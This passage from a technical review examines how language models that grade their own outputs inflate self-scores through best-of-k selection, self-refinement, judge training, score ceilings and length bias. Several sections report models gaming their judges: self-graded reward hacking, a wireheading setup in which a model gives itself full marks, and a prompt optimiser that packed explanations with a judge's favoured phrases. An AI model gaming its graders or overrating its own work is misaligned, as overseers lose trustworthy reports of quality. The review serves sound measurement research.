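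The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every response. Under these assumptions, the chosen response keeps getting better as $k$ grows. Real judges may make rarer and larger errors. If a stock phrase earns full marks for 2% of responses, all of them bad, and no other response gets full marks, a bad response wins 8% of the time with four candidates and 48% with 32. A judge with this flaw could still look accurate on a random sample of responses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which a model predicts past data almost perfectly but is badly wrong about the option it ranks highest.

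### Inflation from noise alone

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the same formula and tested it where no model grades its own work. They had Alibaba's Qwen models improve the instruction in their own prompt. At each step, the model wrote four new versions of the instruction, a script scored each version by the share of test questions the model answered correctly with it, and the loop kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection.

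The script compared answers with a key, so the errors came only from the small number of questions, but they were still large. When the loop chose among instructions using 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the other questions, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A version of the formula that accounts for the acceptance rule predicted the average overstatement well for changes the loop accepted at its first step. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points and Hu and Tang observed 9.1, though it was off by several points for individual tasks. The formula fit later steps less well because the loop reused the same questions.

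The loop could also report gains when accuracy had not improved. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that already worked well. In their four planned runs, the loop with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but accuracy on the other questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

### Choosing among sampled translations

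Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with models that judge their own responses. They had three open models translate 100 sentences from Yoruba to English, sampling $k$ translations of each sentence. Each model scored its own translations from −25 to 0 by listing their errors. The outside scores came from the automatic metric BLEURT, converted to the same scale. The table gives the mean bias, the gap between the two scores, for the translations that each model scored highest.

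| Candidates $k$ | $m_k$ | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Selection cannot explain the bias in the first row, which involves no selection. For DeepSeek-MoE, that bias is 14.8 of the final 18.5 points. It could reflect general leniency, self-preference or a poor grasp of Yoruba, and the test cannot distinguish these causes because each model scored only its own translations.

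The increase further down the table only roughly matches the formula, which predicts that half of the rise from $k = 1$ to $k = 32$ occurs by $k = 4$. About a third of the rise occurred by then for DeepSeek-MoE, and somewhat less than half for LLaMA2-7B. Mixtral's bias fell by 2.3 points at first, although the formula predicts only increases. With 100 sentences and no confidence intervals, this may be chance. LLaMA2-7B's bias barely rose after $k = 8$, perhaps because most sentences by then had a candidate scoring at or near the maximum of 0.

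Xu and colleagues present this experiment under the heading of the self-rewarding pipeline, but they varied the number of candidates without training the models. They expected that training on the chosen translations would increase the bias further, but did not test this. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites the paper as evidence that self-preference grows during self-rewarding training.

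### Ten steps of self-refinement

Most of the paper is about self-refinement, in which the model lists the errors in its translation, rewrites it to correct them, and repeats both steps. The model keeps a new version only if the self-score improves, so this process also selects by self-score.

Xu and colleagues ran ten steps with six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini, on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Bias averaged over the four languages grew for every model. GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the others, but their self-scores also kept rising while their BLEURT scores did not improve.

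In one Yoruba sentence, a speaker refers to four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that have developed diabetes, and the human rater and GPT-4 both scored the translation −11. Over two refinements, GPT-4 mostly swapped synonyms, such as "currently" for "at this point", and didn't fix the mistakes. The human score went to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4 raised its own score to 0.

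To check the automatic scores, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translation examples from before and after the ten steps for each of three models.

| Model | Human score, before → after | Self-score, before → after | Reported bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |

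The human scores hardly moved, so almost all of the growth in bias came from the self-scores. Gemini's mean scores before refinement imply a bias of 8.4, not the 9.62 in the paper, which would make the growth in Gemini's bias slightly larger. With only one annotator, we can't tell how much another would have disagreed, but the direction matches the BLEURT results.

The experiment cannot rule out that selection alone produced the whole 6.4-point rise in GPT-4's self-score. After ten refinements, the kept version of a sentence would have the highest of eleven scores. If every version were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, that score would on average be 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. Errors with a standard deviation of about 4 points would then be enough to explain the rise, and errors of that size are plausible on a scale where one major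 mistake lowers the score by 5 points. However, successive versions of a sentence resemble each other, so their errors are probably not independent.

Rewriting could also inflate the score directly, because the model removes the phrases it has just criticised and may then find no faults even if the translation is still wrong. A paraphrase test by Xu and colleagues gives some evidence that this can happen without selection. They took 100 translations by a separate system, Madlad400-10b, and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini to reword them without trying to improve them. Before the rewording, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations lower than BLEURT did. Afterwards, all three models' bias had increased, mainly because BLEURT scores fell while the models treated the paraphrases as improvements. However, BLEURT compares each translation with a single reference, so it may have penalised some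 harmless rewording.

The refined translations did improve in fluency and understandability, as measured by UniEval, an automatic metric that scores different qualities of a text separately. A judge that gives weight to smooth English will then score them higher for a real improvement that has little to do with accuracy.

On two other tasks, Xu and colleagues could check responses by rule. In the first, a model had to write a text containing about 30 given words. GPT-3.5-Turbo included all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and in about 20% by the fifth step. Its bias still grew, because its estimate of its success rose faster than its actual success. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the bias of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini also increased over the steps, even when the researchers replaced the model's verdict with a majority vote over ten further solutions.

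Larger models were less prone to the effect. Of three Llama 2 models translating from Yoruba, the one with 70 billion parameters stopped gaining bias after the fifth step, while those with 7 and 13 billion continued. Better feedback also helped. When a separate model that could see the reference translation listed the errors, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini had less bias and their BLEURT scores rose. The models could evidently improve their translations when given a list of errors, which suggests that their own judgments had limited their improvement.

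### Essays rated with and without the history

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a loop without selection, because it keeps every revision whatever its score. They began with 23 college application essays by human writers. One copy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores out of ten, and another copy of the same model revised it. Each essay went through five revisions.

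The judge and the author were each given either one or three earlier steps of the exchange. The four combinations produced 92 series of essays per model. Three human annotators rated each version using the judge's grading rules, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series. Pan and colleagues also had the same model rate each version without the earlier exchange.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revisions. In one published series about a school choral-speaking team, the judge's average score across the criteria rose from 5.8 to 8.6 in two revisions. The author then returned the essay almost unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7. This two-point drop on nearly the same text shows how inconsistent a judge can be, though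 the judge was also given a longer history the second time.

The judge and the humans both saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Human scores for style, depth and detail levelled off after the first revision or later declined. The translations similarly became more fluent but no more accurate.

When GPT-3.5 judged the essays without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores were close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge misread the grading rules in the same ways because they are copies of one model. But if the essays had come to exploit weaknesses in GPT-3.5's judgment, it should have overrated them without the history too. The inflation seems to depend on what the judge had read before. In effect, the judge's scoring drifted even though its weights didn't change.

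Whether the author and judge saw the same amount of history mattered more than how much they saw. When both saw the same number of earlier steps, the scores diverged, and more strongly with three steps than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, a modest gap could easily have gone undetected. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) may explain why history matters, since it reports that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output that the researchers attribute to another model.

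GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and its human ratings rose again in the later revisions. Pan and colleagues suggest that model size may explain this, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the Llama 2 comparison is better evidence of the effect of size.

The effect of shared history does not carry over directly to self-rewarding training. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the judge sees an instruction and a single response, without earlier drafts or feedback. This setup is closer to the condition in which GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters.

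### Newer models

All of these translation and essay experiments used models released in early 2024 or before, several generations ago. In a partial follow-up, *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B and a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and revise their answers over several steps. They grouped the answers by confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. The mismatch grew over the revisions because the models became overconfident. The newer model's accuracy improved over the steps when it had room for long reasoning, so a stronger model can improve its answers and still become overconfident. This is not an exact replication of the earlier results, because confidence in an answer is different from a score for its quality.

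In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that process images and text graded one another's conversations and their own. After the researchers subtracted each judge's general leniency and each model's average quality, every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did so by 12.9 points. Some of this may be poor judging, because under this method a judge that gives every model the same score will appear to favour itself if its own work is below average.

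### What training adds to selection

Selection returns only responses that the model already produces, and choosing among $k$ candidates makes any response at most $k$ times as likely as before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore distinguishes three cases: selection from a fixed model, repeated adaptation to a fixed judge, and loops in which the judge also changes.

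Repeated training on the winners can make a rare flaw common. If one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that always gets the highest score, choosing the best of only four candidates puts the phrase in about one winner in 2,500. If each new model reproduced the previous round's winners exactly, which real training does only approximately, about 10% of responses would contain the phrase after five rounds of selection and training.

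Scores can inflate without any change to the weights, as long as something else, such as a prompt, carries over from one attempt to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another model's prompt so that every explanation began with set phrases full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. Wahi reports that the judge went from accepting 23.1% of explanations to accepting 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

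Random errors cannot accumulate in this way. If four responses are equally good and one wins because of a lucky judgment, nothing in its text explains the win, so a model trained on such winners learns nothing from them and its next responses will get the same average self-score as before. If the mean self-score of all sampled responses rises from round to round by more than chance would explain, the random part of the selection effect cannot be the cause. Either the judge has changed or the responses have, by getting better or by acquiring features that the judge consistently overrates.

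The mean self-score of the winners alone is harder to interpret. If the number of candidates and the spread of both quality and error stay fixed, selection inflates this mean by the same amount in every round and doesn't widen the gap between self-scores and outside scores. But training may also make a model's responses more alike. In the example with both variances equal to 1, the best of four has an expected error of 0.73. If the differences in quality disappear and the random errors stay the same size, the expected error rises to 1.03. The winners' score gap then grows by 0.3 even though the judge is no worse, and choosing the highest-scoring response no longer improves quality.

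## Why do self-assigned scores approach the maximum, and what does that hide?

If a newer judge gives the same responses higher scores, the judge must have changed, because choosing among responses cannot raise the score of any one of them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides the clearest case. Its procedure trained the judge on its own judgments for two rounds. To test the change in scoring, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each held-out prompt, and the judge scored every response eleven times. The mean score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to above 4.7 after the two rounds. Better responses cannot explain the rise, since all of them came from the same unchanged model. The rise closed at least two thirds of the 0.9-point gap between the original mean and the maximum.

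### How the preference for high scores grew

Meta-Rewarding doesn't directly reward the judge for giving high scores. Training reinforces a judgment only if the meta-judge prefers it to another judgment of the same response. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses a more direct arrangement, in which a model writes a response and a grade for it between 0 and 1, then receives that grade as its reward. An honest grade for an imperfect response is below 1, so the model gets more reward by always writing 1, even for nonsense. In Meta-Rewarding, the scores rose through the following loop.

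1. Judge training uses the response to each prompt whose scores vary most, and on such responses a preference for high scores has the most effect.
2. In round 1, the meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.04% of the time.
3. The Elo calculation adds up these results. Suppose five of the eleven judgments give a 5 and six give a 4, and judgments with equal scores win equally often. At a 63.04% win rate for the higher score, each judgment that gives a 5 wins an average of 5.8 of its ten match-ups, and each that gives a 4 wins 4.3. The top-rated judgment is therefore more likely to be one that gives a 5.
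4. DPO on the winning and losing judgments then makes high scores more probable.
5. The same weights then serve as the next meta-judge. In round 2, the judgment with the higher score won 97.68% of the time, so its odds of winning rose from 1.7 to 1 in round 1 to 42 to 1.

The team did not test why the preference grew so quickly. One plausible reason is that the prompt asks the meta-judge to pick the more accurate of two judgments. A model that has learned to give a response a 5 will probably pick a judgment that also gives it a 5 over one that gives it a 3.

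If a response's eleven scores scatter around the right value, the higher of two scores should be more accurate only about half the time. Some preference for the higher score could be justified if the judge had been too strict, but a rate of 97.68% means the meta-judge was choosing almost entirely by score.

The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment it saw first, picking it in 43.92% of comparisons in round 1 and 68.11% in round 2. When both judgments gave the same score, the share rose from 47.79% to 87.75%. By round 2, the verdict depended mostly on the scores when they differed and mostly on position when they were equal, so the reasoning in the judgments had little influence on which one the model learned from.

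The trained judge also began to give scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric awards only whole points. The team sees a benefit in the extra values, which allow finer distinctions among good responses. Overall, though, they are less positive. They write that the judge's tendency towards high scores sped up saturation and made it harder for the judge to tell responses apart, and that further improvements became hard to detect as scores approached the maximum. But the harm was limited, since the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the seed model's responses stayed roughly level or rose over the two rounds, and the model's outside win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising.

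### Leniency without evidence of self-preference

The higher scores show that the judge became more lenient, but not that it favoured its own work more, because the paper does not report the judge's mean score for responses from any unrelated source. The same judges scored 580 human-ranked responses from Open Assistant, which could have served as a control, but the paper reports only how well those scores matched the human ranking. If the mean score of those responses had also risen by 0.6, general leniency could explain the whole shift.

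The seed model's responses also have no outside scores on the five-point scale. The initial mean of 4.1 may have been too high, too low or about right, so the experiment measures how much the judge's scores changed but not how far they ended up from outside ratings.

### The ceiling effect

A judge that is already giving the maximum cannot raise its score any further, so the score gap can stop growing even though the judge is becoming more lenient. Let $O$ be the outside score of a response, $b$ the amount by which the judge would overrate it on a scale without a maximum, and $M$ the maximum of the actual scale. The recorded gap is

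$$
G_{\text{recorded}} = \min(b,\; M - O)
$$

The table applies this to a five-point scale with invented numbers.

| Outside score | True overrating | Score without a maximum | Recorded self-score | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

When the true overrating grows from 1.0 to 1.5, the recorded gap stays at 1.0. If the responses then improve to an outside score of 4.3, the gap shrinks to 0.7, although the judge is as lenient as before. A researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that the judge had become more accurate. (For answers marked right or wrong, the same limit means that the gap can never exceed one minus the accuracy.)

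The maximum score starts to hide overrating before the mean self-score is close to 5. Suppose half of the responses deserve a 3 and half deserve a 5, and the judge would overrate all of them by one point. The weaker responses receive a 4, but the stronger ones can receive only a 5. The mean self-score is 4.5 and the mean deserved score is 4, so the recorded gap is 0.5, half the true overrating. The share of responses at the maximum, 50% here, is a better sign of this problem than the mean.

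A maximum can also hide self-preference. Suppose a judge overrates all responses by 0.5 and its own by another 0.5. Its own responses have an outside score of 4.5, so they would get 5.5, but the scale caps them at 5.0. The control responses have an outside score of 3.5 and get 4.0. Both sets appear overrated by 0.5, so subtracting the control gives an estimate of zero self-preference. The ceiling affects the better set first, which in a successful training run is often the model's own responses.

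Outside scores can approach the maximum too. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to reward translation models, found that the human scores of randomly chosen translations often clustered near the top of the scale. To get a usable test of ranking, the researchers included in every group the translations with the lowest and highest human scores for that sentence. If self-scores and outside scores are both near the maximum, the gap between them will be close to zero however lenient the judge has become.

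### Ties, discarded pairs and lost training signal

Saturation also weakens training, because scores provide a training signal only when they differ. The original Self-Rewarding procedure has the model judge each of four responses three times, and discards the prompt if the highest and lowest average scores are equal. Suppose the judge cannot tell the four responses apart, and each score is independently 5 with probability $p$ and 4 otherwise. The share of prompts lost to ties is then about 4% for $p = 0.5$, 29% for $p = 0.9$, 54% for $p = 0.95$ and 89% for $p = 0.99$. In most of the pairs that survive at $p = 0.95$, one or two random 4s determine which response loses, so the model trains on noise.

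Real responses differ in quality, which makes ties rarer, but averaging more judgments does not eliminate them. The Meta-Rewarding paper compared its judge with GPT-4 on response pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, and reported agreement both with ties counted as half and with ties excluded. These figures imply that the judge's eleven-score averages tied on roughly 17% of pairs before the two rounds, 9% after round 1 and 23% after round 2, so the additional scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9 evidently did not prevent ties.

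The team's rule of pairing a short winner with a long loser has a particular problem when all seven responses tie. If their average scores were equal, the rule as the paper states it would choose the pair by length alone.

Many newer systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of DPO. This method samples a group of responses to a prompt, scores them and calculates an advantage for each one:

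$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}
$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ and sd is the standard deviation of the scores within the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If all the scores are equal, whether 1 or 5, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

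A nearly saturated group can be worse than a fully saturated one. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4.9 give advantages of 0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the last. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. An accidental deduction of a tenth of a point can therefore affect the update as much as a real failure would. Some versions of GRPO skip this division, so small differences in score produce small updates.

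### Saturation when no model rates itself

Scores can approach the maximum even when the judge and the writer are separate models. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a programming task. A frozen second model turned the reasoning into code, which automatic tests then checked. Half of the planner's reward came from the tests. The other half was a score for the quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the second model's success rate.

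In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored quality on a rubric with a maximum of ten. It gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples. The mean, rescaled so that full marks equal 1, was 0.990, so the other 27 samples averaged about 0.78. The system trained with these scores solved about 51.5% of the test problems. Training without any quality score reached 52.3%, and training with a reward model that had learned to rank sound reasoning above deliberately flawed versions reached 54.9%.

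Han and colleagues attribute the weak result to saturation, since a quality score that is almost always 1 leaves only the other parts of the reward to guide training. But they did not train a planner with the score fixed at 1, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from saturation and how much from errors in the remaining scores. The judge belonged to the same model family as the planner, a Qwen2.5-7B model, so a bias toward familiar writing could have raised the scores, although the judge's weights never changed.

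In the translation study by Yang and colleagues, the judges are less closely related to the writers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored translations from other systems, either one at a time or with all candidates for a sentence in the same prompt. Accuracy is how often the scores put two translations in the right order. The table shows the share of maximum scores as a range over seven test sets, and accuracy as an average over the test sets with outside rankings.

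| Judge | Method | Share of translations at the maximum | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One at a time | 28–64% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All together | 22–40% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One at a time | 19–47% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All together | 3–13% | 67.7% |

Random scores would have an accuracy of 40.0%. The difference between the methods was largest on a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the judge had to prefer an expert's translation to the best of four from a weaker model. Gemini did so 51.3% of the time when it scored the translations separately and 88.9% when it saw them together. The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error if one translation is better, so part of the improvement comes from fewer ties. Fewer ties still help training, because a tie provides no signal.

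Yang and colleagues also trained translation models on rewards of both kinds. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored translations one at a time, the reward rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum. Scores out of 100 from a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 85.5 to 89.0 for translations from Chinese into English but fell from 65.7 to 8.2 for translations from English into seven other languages. The translation model had learned to answer in English instead of the target language, and the reward model did not penalise this. Training with a reward model that compared all candidates raised the score for translations from English to 83.9.

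The near-maximum reward therefore hid an almost complete failure on some languages. But the cause cannot only be that a model scored each answer separately and explained its verdict. Another reward model, trained on pairwise preferences, gave scores without reasoning and also led to answers in the wrong language, although the average for the seven languages fell only to 64.9.

Scores can also saturate because the responses have become too good for the grading criteria to distinguish. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write both the responses and the grading criteria for each prompt, while a smaller frozen model did the scoring. Among 32,653 groups of eight responses, 24.5% had identical scores for all eight. In 95.5% of these tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and in only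 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less. Ties therefore usually occurred because every response met the criteria. The average standard deviation of scores within a group also fell over the run, from 0.073 to 0.064.

The paper also examines an earlier method that alternates between training the responses and training the criteria on a fixed schedule. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups in which every response got the same score stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. With so few prompts, the size of that increase is uncertain. Average performance on five outside tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

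High scores from a frozen judge may be correct. A model that has learned to meet all the criteria deserves full marks on them, and saturation then means only that the test has become too easy. The summarisation scores in *Preserving What Matters* (2026) are similarly ambiguous. A judge scored summaries out of ten for the absence of invented content, and all 90 averages, across three models, three datasets and ten languages, were between 9.95 and 10.00. The summaries may have contained almost no invented content, or the judge may have missed it. Either way, the scores were of little use for choosing the best model.

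### Measurements that work near the maximum

Once many self-assigned scores reach the maximum, the recorded gap between self-assigned and outside scores understates overrating, so researchers should report the share of responses at the maximum alongside the gap for every round. If that share is large and the outside scores can still rise, the recorded gap is a lower limit on the true gap. A gap that stops growing while that share rises is not evidence that the judge has stabilised.

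Ranking accuracy ignores the level of the scores, so it remains informative, but it depends heavily on how researchers count ties. If a judge gives both responses the same score in 60% of pairs and orders 80% of the other pairs correctly, its accuracy is 80% with ties left out, 62% with ties counted as half and 32% with ties counted as errors. Leaving ties out would hide most of the damage from saturation, so researchers should report the tie rate beside the accuracy.

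The comparison also has to be made within prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, and its scores tied on 67% of pairs. Choosing the highest-scored response achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

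A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale, while the scores of two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. The larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, showed the stronger ceiling effect. All the judges scored the same pool of solutions, so solution quality cannot explain the difference.

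In that study, changing the judging prompt shifted the GPT-OSS scores but hardly changed their order, with rank correlations above 0.9. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares numerical scales and finds that larger models are generally better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In several model families, the larger models are also less sensitive to the choice of scale. These results suggest that researchers should test a new scale on the particular judge before relying on it.

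Pairwise comparison avoids the maximum because the judge only picks the better of two responses. Landesberg's judge achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement when it compared two responses, up from 21.1% when it scored each one separately. Comparisons can still produce ties, though. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested how well models judge a document's relevance to a search, between about 24% and 45% of comparisons had no clear winner because the verdict changed when the two items swapped places. Among the comparisons with a consistent verdict, every model was right more than 85% of the time.

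Comparisons also discard the level of the scores. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge ranking a group of translations may give the best one a high score even if all of them are poor. Such scores can guide training, but the same score can mean different quality in different groups, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a judge has become more lenient. To measure the score gap, they still need scores for responses judged individually.

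When a judge's scores crowd near the maximum, researchers can measure its leniency by adding a set of deliberately weak responses to the audit and keeping that set fixed throughout training. If the set's mean score rises from 2.5 to 3.4 between an earlier judge and a later one, the maximum has not cut off any of the 0.9-point increase. The judge's scoring of strong responses may not have changed by the same amount, so the increase can't simply be added to the recorded gap. But it can show that the judge is still drifting after the scores of the model's own responses have stopped moving.

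## Is growing response length a sign of a growing gap?

A judge with a slight preference for long responses can make a model write longer in every round, and self-scores then rise with length. The effect builds up through the choice of training pairs:

1. Among the responses to a prompt, longer ones tend to get higher self-scores, so the winner of a pair is usually longer than the loser.
2. DPO makes winners more probable relative to losers, and the next model writes longer responses.
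3. The judge scores these responses higher, partly for their length, and again picks the longest ones more often as winners.

Let $r$ be the correlation between self-score and length among the responses to one prompt. If both follow normal distributions, the highest-scoring of $k$ responses is on average $r\,m_k$ standard deviations longer than the mean response, where $m_k$ is again the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. The lowest-scoring response is shorter by the same amount. If $r$ is 0.2, lengths have a standard deviation of 400 characters and the model samples four responses, the winner is on average about 82 characters longer than the mean and the loser 82 shorter. This difference would be hard to notice in a single pair, but a preference for length persists over thousands of pairs while random scoring errors cancel out.

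If self-scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the first 82 extra characters add less than 0.02 points to the self-score. An increase of 1,500 characters would add 0.3 points if the relationship stayed linear.

The training method can add to the growth. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, DPO encourages verbosity whenever winners are systematically longer than losers. The DPO loss also depends on length directly, because $d(y)$ is a sum over all tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.001, $d(y)$ rises by 0.3 for a 300-token response and by 0.6 for a 600-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes part of the verbosity of DPO-trained models to this dependence and reduces it by using the same number of tokens from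 both responses in a pair. Length growth therefore doesn't prove that the judge prefers long responses.

### Length and win rate in Self-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues report that responses to the AlpacaEval instructions became much longer as the win rate rose, and they did not correct the win rate for length.

| Model | Mean response length | Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1,092 | 9.94% |
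| M2 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| M3 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

The unit is probably characters, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses for the same test. Length grew by 42% in the first round of training on self-scores and by 64% in the second. With the standard deviation of 400 characters assumed above, the longest of four responses would be only about 410 characters longer than average, so copying the winners could not add 1,000 characters in one round, even if the judge scored only length. Either lengths varied much more than that, or DPO made the model's responses longer than the winners. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports evidence that DPO can have this effect. DPO lengthened responses substantially even on two datasets of human preferences, where no model judged its own work.

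The win rate doubled over the same two rounds, but it doesn't measure quality alone. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% without any training. That 8.7-point gain is close to the 10.5-point gain from M1 to M3.

M1 was also at a disadvantage because its responses were about half as long as those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 2,049 characters. M3 no longer had this disadvantage, since its responses were a quarter longer than the baseline's. A length correction would probably raise M1's win rate and lower M3's. For an older version of GPT-4 that averaged 1,140 characters, close to M1's length, the correction raised the win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. The corrected gain from self-rewarding would therefore be smaller than 10.5 points, perhaps much smaller.

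Length is unlikely to explain all of it, though. Asking Alpaca 7B, a weak early model, for more detail raised its win rate only from 2.6% to 2.9%, so poor responses do not win just by being long. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested ordinary DPO on three sizes of one model family, with and without a control for length. The control reduced the gains in win rate from 4.73 to 3.20 points, from 6.47 to 5.10 and from 8.33 to 6.96, so most of the improvement remained. Human raters also preferred the later Self-Rewarding models, but humans can favour long responses too, and Yuan and colleagues name length as a possible factor.

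### Length control as an experiment

The team behind Meta-Rewarding blamed the judge's preference for long responses and changed how the procedure selects pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest self-scores among the responses to a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number that sets the width of two score tiers:

$$
\text{top tier} = \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big], \qquad \text{bottom tier} = \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]
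$$

The shortest response in the top tier becomes the winner, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the loser. With $\rho = 0$, the rule goes back to pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

These seven invented responses show the effect:

| Self-score | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,600 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 1,300 |

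Without length control, the winner has 2,600 characters and the loser 1,300. With $\rho = 0.3$, the top tier covers self-scores from 4.5 to 4.8 and the bottom tier covers 3.8 to 4.1. The winner now has 1,700 characters and the loser 1,900, so the pair teaches the model to write slightly shorter responses. But the difference in self-score between winner and loser falls from 1.0 to 0.6. It can fall as low as $1 - 2\rho$ times the full range of self-scores, which is a fifth of the range at $\rho = 0.4$. Stronger length control therefore gives errors in the self-scores more influence.

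The team tested several settings in round 4 of a self-rewarding baseline, which used the same model without judge training. All versions continued from the same round-3 model.

| Version | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3, starting point | 34.59% | 34.87% | 1,967 |
| Round 4, no control ($\rho = 0$) | 36.11% | 34.68% | 2,063 |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.37% | 35.49% | 2,005 |
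| Round 4, $\rho = 0.3$ | 31.95% | 35.83% | 1,806 |
| Round 4, filter at 2,500 characters | 33.33% | 32.90% | 1,982 |

The version without length control has the highest raw win rate, while the version with $\rho = 0.3$ has a lower one than no further training. Their order reverses on the length-controlled win rate. Without length control, the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points over round 3 while the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.2, so the apparent progress may have come from longer responses alone.

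The differences are small for a test of 805 instructions. The standard error of a win rate near 35% can be as large as 1.7 points, and the table has one training run per setting. The 1.15-point advantage in length-controlled win rate for $\rho = 0.3$ over no control could easily be chance. The 4.16-point drop in raw win rate is less likely to be chance, but it still could be.

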